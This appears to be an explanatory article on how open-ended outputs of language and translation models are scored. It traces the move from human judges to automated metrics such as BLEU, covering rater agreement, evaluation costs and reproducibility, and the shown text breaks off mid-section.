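# How the evaluation of language models on open-ended questions moves from human judges to automated metrics

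## Open-ended questions and the ways to score an answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Researchers evaluate one by giving it questions or tasks and scoring what it writes, which is harder for some kinds of question than for others. "What is the capital of Peru?" is a closed question because it has one correct answer, Lima, which a few lines of code can look for. "Why did the character lie?" is an open-ended question, one with many acceptable answers that differ in wording, content or quality. Tasks such as translating a letter or summarising a news report are also open-ended, so researchers in translation and summarisation had to find ways to score such output long before chatbots were common. At first people judged the output. Later, programs that approximate people's judgements took over most of the routine work, and the same shift is now under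 way for language models in general.

In *Lecture 12* of a Stanford course on language processing, Hashimoto says that closed tasks have a few correct answers, while open-ended tasks have thousands, more than any annotator could write down. Answers to open-ended tasks can also be better or worse, like explanations of a lie, rather than just right or wrong, like Lima and Quito.

Readers of a story might be asked why a boy tells his mother that he broke a vase when his sister broke it. One reader answers, "He wanted to keep his sister out of trouble." Another writes, "So that their mother would not punish her." A teacher would accept both, but a program that looked for an exact match with the first would mark the second wrong. Counting shared words does not help. The two answers have no words in common, while "He wanted to keep himself out of trouble" misreads the story but repeats seven of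 the nine words in the first answer.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines scoring as deciding whether a model's response *R* belongs to the set *A* of all correct answers to a question. Comparing two strings is enough when *A* has one member, but when *A* includes every paraphrase of every good explanation, nobody can write a complete list to compare the response with.

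Exact matching has this problem even on factual questions with short answers. In *Tomayto, Tomahto*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) showed raters pairs of answers that did not match exactly, one stored and one from a question-answering system. The raters considered 55% of the pairs equivalent. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) sorts the failures of exact matching by cause: in 50.3% the system gave the stored answer in other words, in 20.6% the question asked for a list, and in 15.0% the system's answer was more or less specific than the stored one.

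### People, metrics and fixed answers

Researchers have three ways to score an open-ended answer. They can ask people to judge it, compute an automatic metric, or rewrite the question so that it has a fixed answer.

In human evaluation, readers rate or compare a model's outputs. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) explain in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that the field treats this as its gold standard, including when it develops new metrics, because the text is meant for people. But human evaluation is expensive and slow, and ratings are often inconsistent between readers. The slowness may matter most in daily work. Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020), in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, describe a researcher who makes a small change to a model and then waits days for the ratings, which would be unworkable for someone who tries twenty such changes a week.

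An automatic metric scores outputs without a person reading each one. Most metrics compare the output with a reference, which is an answer, translation or summary usually written by a person. In the vase story, the reference could be "He wanted to keep his sister out of trouble." The older metrics, such as BLEU for translation, count the words and phrases that the output shares with the reference. Later ones turn both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are. The newest kind is a model judge, a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models, with or without a reference.

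An automated metric is fast and scores every system by the same procedure, but it measures something that only sometimes tracks quality. In an example from Hashimoto's lecture, a student is asked about the course, and the reference answer is "Heck yes!" A word-overlap score gives "Yup." a zero and "Heck no!" 0.67. Hashimoto adds that overlap metrics, which are already poor for translation, get worse as tasks become more open-ended, first with summaries and then with dialogue and stories.

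*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness on short answers. For a request like "Name three cities in Europe", Paris, Rome and Madrid are as good as Oslo, Prague and Athens. Naming only two cities is a partial answer. Naming three and adding a true remark about each is longer than necessary but harmless, while adding Cairo to the list introduces an error. The team sorted about 8,800 answers into eight such classes, ranked the classes from best to worst, and checked how often a metric gave the better of two answers the higher score. Three word-overlap metrics did so 52% to 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The team's own metric, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, reached 78%. The word-overlap result is more reliable, because the team ranked the classes itself and tuned its metric on a separate part of the same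 dataset.

The remaining way is to turn the open-ended question into a multiple-choice one. "Why did the boy lie?" is given four options, among them "to protect his sister" and "to get attention", and grading only requires comparing letters. This takes little effort and is objective, and two laboratories with the same answer key will always agree on a score. But as Chandak and colleagues describe it, the task changes from generating a correct answer to separating it from incorrect ones, and a model can sometimes do this without understanding anything. They trained a small model to choose among the options with the question hidden. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of exam-style questions with ten options each, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

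Removing the questions that one model can answer from the options alone may not stop a stronger model from doing so. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this filter on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, eight times in shuffled order, and dropped each question that it got right at least five times. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 remaining questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, but a stronger model, GPT-5.6, still scored 51.5%. The likely reason is that the wrong options do not read like real law, so spotting them may well take legal knowledge, but not the knowledge needed to answer the question. The problem does not affect LEXam, another set of law questions, where the options are pointers such as "i and iii" and models that see only the options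 do no better than chance.

A more direct test is to ask the same questions with and without their options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with twelve models and 2,576 medical exam questions, using a model judge to compare each free answer with the answer key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The judge does not seem to be at fault, since an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts. But some of the fall probably reflects unclear questions rather than missing knowledge, because many exam questions need their options to show what sort of answer is expected. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all of their questions, whereas Chandak and colleagues, when preparing two benchmarks for free answers, kept only those that were specific enough without options and had a single correct answer, which removed more than half. The gap between the larger and smaller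 models from each provider was also wider without options, at 13.4 points compared with 10.1.

Free answers are harder to score because a person or a model has to grade them. In the video-question experiments of *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), multiple choice gave higher scores than open-ended answering on every dataset. But replacing one model judge with another shifted the open-ended scores for identical answers by up to 14.7 rating points, a variation that doesn't arise when answers are scored against a key.

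Chandak and colleagues favour a compromise they call answer matching, in which the model answers freely and a second model decides only whether the response means the same as a reference. They tested it on mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can check the answers, and measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Answer matching with a small model scored 0.97 and multiple choice 0.26. This is strong evidence for using answer matching on questions that have one correct answer in many wordings. The evidence does not extend to questions with several different correct answers, as the team points out, and they name translation and summarisation as tasks the method does not fit. The question about the boy's lie is a borderline case. Matching is adequate if protecting his sister is the only sensible explanation, but one reference is too few if the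 story also supports guilt about an earlier quarrel.

Benchmark designers have mostly stayed with answers that a program can check. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published from 2018 to 2024. For at least part of their scoring, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching, 17.1% used model judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Yet free response was the most common answer format, used at least in part by nearly half of the benchmarks.

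### What it means for a score to be good

Whether a metric can stand in for people depends on what one wants from it, and a few terms keep the different demands apart.

A metric can agree with human readers at item level, on the scores of individual outputs, or at system level, on which system is better on average. (Work on machine translation, such as *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), uses "segment level" for item level.) A metric can agree with readers at system level even when it disagrees with them on most individual outputs. Suppose readers give system A's four answers 5, 1, 4 and 2 points and system B's 2, 3, 1 and 2, while a metric gives A's answers 1, 5, 2 and 4 and B's 3, 1, 2 and 2. A averages 3 and B averages 2 in both sets of scores, although the metric disagrees with the readers on seven of the eight answers. Such a metric could still pick the better system, but it would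 be useless for telling a user whether a particular answer is any good.

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another judge makes it. A reader who gives an answer 4 points on Monday and 2 on Friday is unreliable. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, take the exact definition from educational testing. An observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between systems:

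reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

If true differences contribute a variance of 3 and random error a variance of 1, reliability is 3/4. Researchers can't observe the true scores, so they estimate reliability, for instance by scoring the same outputs twice and correlating the two sets of scores.

Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Counting the words in an essay is perfectly reliable, because the count never changes, but it is a poor measure of the essay's quality. Xiao and colleagues connect low validity with systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction every time. Averaging over more answers reduces random error, but it does not remove a systematic error such as a metric's bias towards long answers. A common way to validate a metric is to show that its scores correlate with those of expert readers, which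 assumes that the readers' scores are sound.

### A pattern to test

The history of scoring open-ended text seems to follow a regular course. As a claim that the record could contradict, it runs like this:

1. People judge the outputs, and their judgements become the standard.
2. Somebody builds a metric to imitate those judgements and checks it against them.
3. The metric takes over routine comparison, because it is fast and cheap.
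4. The systems change, until their outputs no longer resemble those on which the metric passed its check.
5. People judge again, to see whether the metric still agrees with them.

The claim would be doubtful if metrics kept agreeing with people from one generation of systems to the next, or if metrics usually spread without anyone checking them. The last step is also less certain than it seems, because researchers may keep using a metric after a bad result. Sai and colleagues plotted yearly citations of the early overlap metrics and marked the years in which major criticisms came out. The criticisms had no visible effect on citations, which they attributed to the lack of a feasible alternative.

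Automated metrics can take over without human judges disappearing. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% used automatic metrics throughout the period. The share with model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a model judge against people. Model judges may be replacing human evaluation in the field as a whole, but this is less clear within individual papers. After adjusting for year, task and conference, papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human evaluation too.

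Topic modelling fits the pattern only in part. A topic model sorts a large collection of documents into themes and presents each theme as a list of words. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) recount in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* that the field began with an automatic measure of how well a model predicts unseen text. Human tests followed in 2009 and showed that this measure disagreed with people's judgements of which themes made sense. Researchers then adopted new automatic scores that did agree with people, and topic model developers stopped running human tests. None of the forty papers on newer, neural topic models that Hoyle and colleagues examined included a systematic human test. Some later studies use human judges again. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) compares automatic scores with almost 4,000 judgements from ten annotators.

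## How people judge text, what it costs and why they disagree

Human scores are the standard for automated metrics, but those scores depend a good deal on who the readers were and what they had to do.

### Ways of asking

Researchers most often ask judges for a rating. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers on text generation and found that judges scored outputs one at a time in 207 of the 478 evaluations they contained. On a typical form, judges rate how coherent a story is from 1 ("lowest") to 5 ("highest"). Ratings are quick to collect and easy to average, but two judges may mean different things by a 3, and one judge's standard may shift after a run of bad stories. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers that relied on crowdworkers,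 people who do small paid tasks through a website. Of the 24 papers with a five-point scale, 19 labelled only its end points. English teachers hired for the study's own experiments said their ratings settled only after 10 to 20 stories.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one instead of rating each on a scale. In *TuringAdvice* (2020), for instance, crowdworkers read about a situation posted on Reddit, then chose the more helpful of two pieces of advice, one from a person and one from a model. Three workers voted on each pair and the majority decided.

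Comparisons produce only wins and losses, so with more than two systems researchers need a way to turn votes into a ranking. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a positive strength *s* and assumes that

probability that A beats B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 75 of 100 with C. If C's strength is 1, B's must be 3, because 3 ÷ (3 + 1) is 75%, and A's must be 4.5, because 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 3) is 60%. The model predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, because 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 1) is about 82%, although nobody has compared them.

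That prediction is only sound if quality can be measured on a single scale. Readers might prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A because it is shorter. If each of these wins occurs at the same rate, the model gives all three systems equal strength, and the ranking doesn't show that readers had clear preferences. A ranking also doesn't show how good the systems are, since one would rank first even if all of them were bad.

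Judges can also mark each error in a text, often with its severity, and a formula may turn the marks into a score. Professional translators work this way under two schemes, MQM and ESA. The marks show a developer what to fix, which a 3 out of 5 does not, but marking is slow and judges often mark different things. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent rounds of human marking on the same translations. They counted two marks as a match if they shared one character. Agreement between rounds was still only 0.51, on a scale where 1 means that every mark had a counterpart. Error marking is also limited for creative or explanatory text, because a dull answer with no mistakes gets the top score.

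Behavioural tests measure how well readers perform a task instead of asking for their opinion. Readers might answer questions after reading a summary or, in topic modelling, spot the word that does not belong in a list. These tests come closer to measuring whether a text serves its purpose, but they were rare in the papers that Howcroft and colleagues read, where 35 of the 478 evaluations measured task performance. The results also depend as much on the reader as on the text. Someone who follows the news can answer questions about a report after reading a poor summary of it.

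### How much judges agree

Percentages of agreement look better than they are, because two judges who never read the answers would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose that two judges label 100 answers as good or bad, that they agree on 80, and that each calls 70% of the answers good. If they had labelled at random at those rates, both would have said "good" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the answers and "bad" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judges covered:

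kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If both judges had called 90% of the answers good, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of −0.11. Most answers from strong models are acceptable, so a low kappa for these models may reflect a shortage of bad answers rather than poor judging.

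Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of judges. It allows for missing scores and can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Almaghout and colleagues use 0.667 as the threshold for tentative agreement, and alpha for the human scores in their main translation test was well below it. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, three teachers had an alpha of 0.54 when they rated how relevant machine-written stories were to a prompt. Their alpha for the grammar of the same stories was 0.00, but the grammar was nearly always good (4.56 out of 5 on average), so there was little real difference for the teachers to agree about.

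Many papers don't report how well their judges agreed. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, hand-coded 284 recent papers in which people judged long generated texts and found that 46% reported a figure for agreement. The coders' own kappa on yes-or-no questions was a little over 0.5, about the same as for the two judges in the example above.

### What a judgement costs

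A single judgement is cheap, but small differences between systems take a great many of them to detect. Say that readers would prefer a new model to the old one 53% of the time in the long run. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and no more than a 5% risk of announcing a difference if the models are really equal. The number of independent comparisons needed is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,180

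Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, 0.25 is the variance of one fifty-fifty vote, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. The formula divides by the square of that difference, so larger differences take far fewer comparisons to detect, and a 60% win rate takes fewer than 200.

Most studies have sample sizes closer to 200 than to 2,000, and the median in Mei and colleagues' papers was 170 outputs. If those were comparisons with one vote each, the study would reliably detect only win rates of about 61% or more. None of the 284 papers used such a calculation to choose its sample size. Extra votes on the same outputs help less than votes on new ones, because they don't show how the systems handle other questions.

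Pay for crowdworkers varies with the length of the text. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) offered $1 for rating 25 sentences, or 4 cents each. Clark, August and colleagues paid $1.25 for five passages of a little over 100 words each in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021). *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) paid $1.50 for a task covering several summaries of one article, and $2 for a set of stories.

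Expert raters can be inexpensive, though doctors and lawyers would presumably charge more than teachers. Karpinska and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 200 short stories, which cost $144 with crowdworkers (24 cents per rating), $187.50 with English teachers they knew (31 cents) and $262.50 with teachers they hired through a freelance site (44 cents).

The teachers' time is harder to find than the money to pay them. They spent an average of 87 seconds on each machine-written story. At that pace, one teacher would need about 106 hours to read 2,180 pairs of stories, which would cost about $2,100 at the roughly $20 an hour the teachers earned.

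### Three sources of disagreement

Judges may disagree because some are careless, because the instructions are unclear, or because they see the matter differently. Using more careful judges would remove only the first kind of disagreement.

Karpinska and colleagues timed workers to find careless ones. The platform's own timings were unreliable because workers open several tasks at once, so the team measured the gap between one submission and the next. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story had actually taken 22. Removing everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds removed about 42% of the ratings. Screening workers by past approval rate and country did not solve the problem. On three different days, the team gave the same 200 human-written stories to fresh groups of screened workers, and alpha for coherence was 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13.

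The team then compared those stories with stories by GPT-2, a 2019 model that often strayed from the prompt. The scores are averages out of 5.

| Judges | Relevance, human-written | Relevance, GPT-2 | Coherence, human-written | Coherence, GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers, one kind of story only | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Crowdworkers, both kinds side by side | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
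| Teachers, one kind at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 | 4.38 | 3.73 |

Crowdworkers who saw only one kind of story barely distinguished the model's stories from human-written ones, while teachers did so easily. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because workers with the same qualifications noticed the difference when they saw both kinds together. The first group seems to have lacked a standard of comparison. The teachers had rated all the human-written stories a week before they saw the model's, so some of their advantage may come from practice rather than expertise. The teachers from the freelance site also rated the human-written stories higher. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites work recommending that crowdworkers judge only certain qualities of a text and that experts judge others, such as usefulness and repetition.

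Unclear instructions are at least as widespread. Howcroft and colleagues found 204 names for the qualities that judges were supposed to assess, and reduced them to 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" alone covered 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammar, readability and likeness to human writing. The papers gave no definition of the quality in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and left out the wording of the question put to judges in 311. The figure of 71 is rough because the researchers often disagreed about what a paper had measured, with an alpha of at most 0.25 in their last agreement test. They attribute this partly to how little the papers explained. The judges in those studies may have had no more information.

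Some disagreement would remain even if judges were perfectly careful and their instructions were perfect. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as slips of attention, from "human label variation", where the differing answers are all plausible. In one of her examples, a person who is asked whether everything is OK replies that they are just mad at their agent. The reply can reasonably be read as a yes or a no, and a majority vote would discard one of those readings. Plank cites a study that found plausible variation in at least a fifth of its data, and she asks researchers to publish each judge's labels instead of only the combined one. If six readers in ten think the boy with the broken vase lied out of loyalty and four think he lied out of guilt, the split is a fact about the story, and a metric that reproduces only the majority view omits the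 second reading.

Karpinska and colleagues arranged a meeting that gives some idea of how the three sources of disagreement compare. Two of the teachers reviewed the 60 cases in which their ratings had differed most. In about 20% of them, one teacher no longer agreed with her own earlier score. Other differences arose because the instructions were unclear. For instance, they did not say whether slang that suited the story counted as bad grammar. The teachers reached a consensus on 80% of the stories and still differed on the rest because one was stricter than the other. These proportions are rough, since people sometimes give way out of politeness. The team also did not ask for ratings of likability, which they considered too subjective, so real differences of view are probably more common than the meeting suggests.

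### When judges share a bias

Judges can agree and still be wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident style hides mistakes. They had language models write 1,500 responses, many under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or hesitant, simple or technical. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another rated overall quality and a third rated how assertive each response was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves annotated 300 examples for each type of error.

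The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers counted, and they missed more when the response was assertive than when it was hesitant. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, but this doesn't show whether confidence raises the rating or better answers sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' annotations is stronger evidence, but the researchers knew the hypothesis when they annotated, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

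Inattention does not explain such results very well. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included responses that belonged to a different question, and the workers correctly rated these below the genuine response over 97% of the time. Yet they also marked the misplaced responses as factually wrong more often, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. Apparently they decided first that a response was bad, and then found factual errors in it because of that.

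Clark and colleagues also found that people focus more on a text's form than on its content. They asked 780 crowdworkers to read five passages each and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. Workers who saw human writing mixed with GPT-2's were right 57.9% of the time. With GPT-3, a larger model from 2020, accuracy was 49.9%, about what guessing would achieve. Alpha was close to zero, meaning that workers agreed about as often as they would by chance. In a sample of 150 explanations, comments on form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content, and workers cited spelling mistakes as evidence both for a human author and for a machine. Three kinds of brief training raised accuracy to 55% at most.

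Readers who can't identify a story's author may still be able to judge its quality, since two equally good stories should be hard to tell apart. These readers' explanations are more worrying than their accuracy, because they show that the readers paid less attention to content. Fluent models make few spelling mistakes, and their errors tend to be in the content.

### Repeating a human evaluation

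The most direct test of reliability is to run the same evaluation again with new judges. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson et al., 2025) reports eight attempts by laboratories to repeat parts of six published studies, using information from the original authors.

In three of the six studies, every repetition put the systems in the original order. One of these had judges rate the readability of questions about children's stories. The new judges were much harsher, and the best system's average fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, but the ranking did not change. In the other three studies, at least one repetition changed the order. For summaries of long documents, one repetition confirmed the original winner and another reversed the result. In a study of style transfer (rewriting a sentence in another style), the system that originally scored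 best for preserving meaning, with 90 out of 100, came last in a repetition, with 46.

The least repeatable of the six had two people check scientific definitions for factual errors. Counting only errors that both judges reported, the original pair found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of three systems' definitions. When a new pair repeated the check, they found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%, so a clear ranking became a near tie.

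Belz and colleagues looked for patterns across the 26 evaluations that the project had repeated since 2023. They used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, to measure how much average scores changed between runs. It averaged 16% when judges compared outputs and 23% when they rated them one at a time. Larger panels and simpler questions also tended to give steadier results. These features often occur together, so with so few studies it is hard to say which matters most. In one of the steadiest evaluations, on paraphrases, about 120 judges in each repetition made a simple choice between two outputs. The median panel in the papers that Mei and colleagues read had three judges.

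## Machine translation: from panels of readers to BLEU and trained metrics

People have judged machine translations since the 1960s. Since 2006, an annual competition called WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, has recorded how both people and metrics score the same systems. Its records show how well metrics have substituted for human judges as translation systems improved.

### Scales for readers

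In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government, published *Language and Machines*, a report on whether machine translation deserved its funding. For an appendix, the psychologist John Carroll took passages of Russian scientific writing in six English translations, three by humans and three by machines. He gave the sentences to two panels of 18 readers, one of which knew Russian.

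The readers rated intelligibility from 1 to 9 without seeing the original. Each point had a description. A 3, for instance, meant that the sentence read like nonsense, but that with enough thought a reader could at least guess at the idea. To measure fidelity, Carroll had readers study the translation, then read the original (or a careful human translation of it, if they didn't know Russian) and rate from 0 to 9 how much new information this second text gave them. A high rating meant that the translation, whether by machine or human, had lost something.

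When ratings were averaged over readers, the two scales agreed closely, and both easily separated the human translations from the machine translations. Carroll recommended at least three or four readers per sentence. That was probably enough in 1966, when machine translations were so much worse than human ones that nearly any reader would have noticed.

In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA wanted to compare systems that translated French, Spanish and Japanese into English. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes the methods it tried. At first, professional translators graded the output the way the government graded human translators, but they had to spend a week or more in one place and reach a consensus. In another method, professionals translated English news articles into other languages, the machines translated them back,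 and readers answered multiple-choice questions about the result. A wrong answer could be due to an error by the machine or by the professional who had first translated the article.

The agency settled on two ratings that any careful English speaker could give. For adequacy, a judge compared a piece of the output with a professional translation and rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning it kept. For fluency, a judge rated the quality of the English from 1 to 5 without seeing the professional translation. Adequacy judges did not need to know the original language because they had the professional translation. A program can make a cruder version of the same comparison.

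### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) at IBM built a program to evaluate machine translations and described it in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They wanted to know every day whether a change to their system had helped, but human evaluations took weeks or months.

BLEU first takes all sequences of one, two, three and four words in the output, called n-grams, and calculates the share of each length that also occurs in the reference. This share is the precision, *p*. If every match counted, an output of "the" repeated seven times would have a single-word precision of 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore clips the count, so that each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any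 one of them.

BLEU then combines the four precisions in a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. In an ordinary average, single words would dominate because long sequences match much less often. Papineni and colleagues treated single-word matches as a rough measure of adequacy and longer matches as a measure of fluency.

Precision alone would reward very short outputs. "His sister" matches perfectly if the reference contains that phrase, whatever else is missing. The last step is therefore a brevity penalty, BP, for output that is shorter than the reference. With *c* for the length of the output in words and *r* for the length of the reference, the whole formula is

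BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Suppose systems translate the French sentence "Il voulait éviter des ennuis à sa sœur", and the reference translation is "He wanted to keep his sister out of trouble", which has nine words. Each of the three outputs below has eight words, so the brevity penalty (BP) is e^(1 − 9/8), or about 0.88.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
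| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He wanted to keep his sister from trouble | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 0.62 |
| He wanted to keep himself out of trouble | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0.44 |
| He meant to spare his sister any trouble | 5/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

For the first output, the product of the precisions is 0.25, its fourth root is 0.71, and the penalty lowers the score to 0.62. The second output gets the meaning wrong and still scores 0.44. The third is a good translation, but it scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and a single precision of zero makes the product zero. Many programs replace a zero with a small number, which would raise the third score to about 0.12.

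Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, not single sentences. It adds up the matches across the set before computing the precisions, so a precision is rarely zero. They also expected a good system's chance mismatches with the reference translations to average out over hundreds of sentences.

### The evidence for BLEU and the objection to it

To validate BLEU, Papineni and colleagues compared Chinese-to-English translations from three machine systems and two people, one of whom was not a native speaker of either language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers who lived in the United States rated each source's translations of 50 sentences on a five-point scale. None of the judges was a professional translator. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

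These correlations rest on only five points. The machine translations had BLEU scores between 0.05 and 0.09 and the human translations scored 0.19 and 0.26, so much of the correlation came from the wide gap between people and machines. The study was good evidence that BLEU could distinguish very different translations, but weaker evidence that it could rank two good systems, which researchers later used it to do.

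BLEU spread quickly. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. Nearly 99% of them reported BLEU, and about three quarters used no other metric, although researchers proposed more than a hundred others in that decade.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) makes the best-known objection to BLEU, arguing that it gives too many different outputs the same score. If we cut an output between every pair of neighbouring words that has no match in the reference, we can put the pieces in any order without lowering the score. The first output in the table above breaks into "he wanted to keep his sister", "from" and "trouble", so "trouble from he wanted to keep his sister" also scores 0.62. An 18-word sentence in the paper breaks into eight pieces,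 which gives 40,320 possible orders, few of which would make sense to a reader. A system could therefore improve a great deal without raising its BLEU score, and a higher score might not mean better translations.

They backed this up with results from real systems. In a 2005 Arabic-to-English evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. People had edited that entry's machine output, so it read well but did not follow the wording of the references. In a second test, three judges rated translations of 300 French sentences by two statistical systems and by Systran, a commercial system with hand-written rules. BLEU placed Systran far below the better statistical system, but the judges did not. The statistical systems had learned from the same kind of parliamentary text that supplied the references, so they tended to use the same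 words.

Callison-Burch and colleagues considered BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems built in the same way, but not for comparing very different systems. This became the usual defence of the metric. Two versions of one system probably choose their words in much the same way, so a difference in score is more likely to come from quality than from style. The defence depends on the systems in a field staying alike, and by the late 2010s neural networks had replaced the statistical systems.

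### How the human standard changed

Human evaluation had problems of its own. In 2007 the organisers of WMT measured how well their judges agreed. As Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) report in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, kappa was 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy on five-point scales. It was 0.37 when judges only had to rank translations of the same sentence. WMT moved to ranking, and it has changed its method several times since. The list of past data that WMT (2026) gives to metric developers shows the order:

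| Method | What the judge does | Years of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | Orders several translations of one sentence | 2008–2015 |
| Direct assessment | Rates one translation on a continuous scale | 2016–2022 |
| MQM | Marks each error with its type and severity | 2020–2024 |
| ESA | Marks errors with their severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100 | 2025 |

Rankings don't show how much better one translation is than another. Direct assessment, which Graham, Baldwin and colleagues developed in 2013, has judges score each translation on a slider from 0 to 100. To correct for strict and lenient judges, it subtracts each judge's average from their scores and divides by their standard deviation. A 90 from someone who averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 1, and so does a 70 from someone who averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. The method also includes deliberately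 damaged translations and discards workers who fail to rate them lower. This made it practical to use large numbers of crowdworkers.

As systems improved, crowdworkers began to rate machine translations as highly as human ones. In 2018 a team at Microsoft announced human parity for Chinese-to-English news translation. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk gave the same translations to professional translators in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). When the professionals read whole documents rather than isolated sentences, they clearly preferred the human versions. Some errors only show in context, such as a name that changes spelling between paragraphs.

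Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) took this further in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, in which professional translators marked every error made by the leading systems from WMT's 2020 competition in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation. The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) and had the whole document in view. In the weighting that Almaghout and colleagues describe, a translation loses 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error, so a passage with one major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma would lose 7.1 points.

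The professionals ranked the systems in a substantially different order from the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had rated several systems as equal to or better than human translations, while the professionals clearly ranked the human translations first. Some metrics based on language models agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowdworkers did. The raters' training seems to matter independently of the marking scheme, because when both groups simply rated translations on one scale, the professionals' ratings were closer to the MQM results.

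The study also cast doubt on earlier checks of metrics that had used crowd ratings as the standard.

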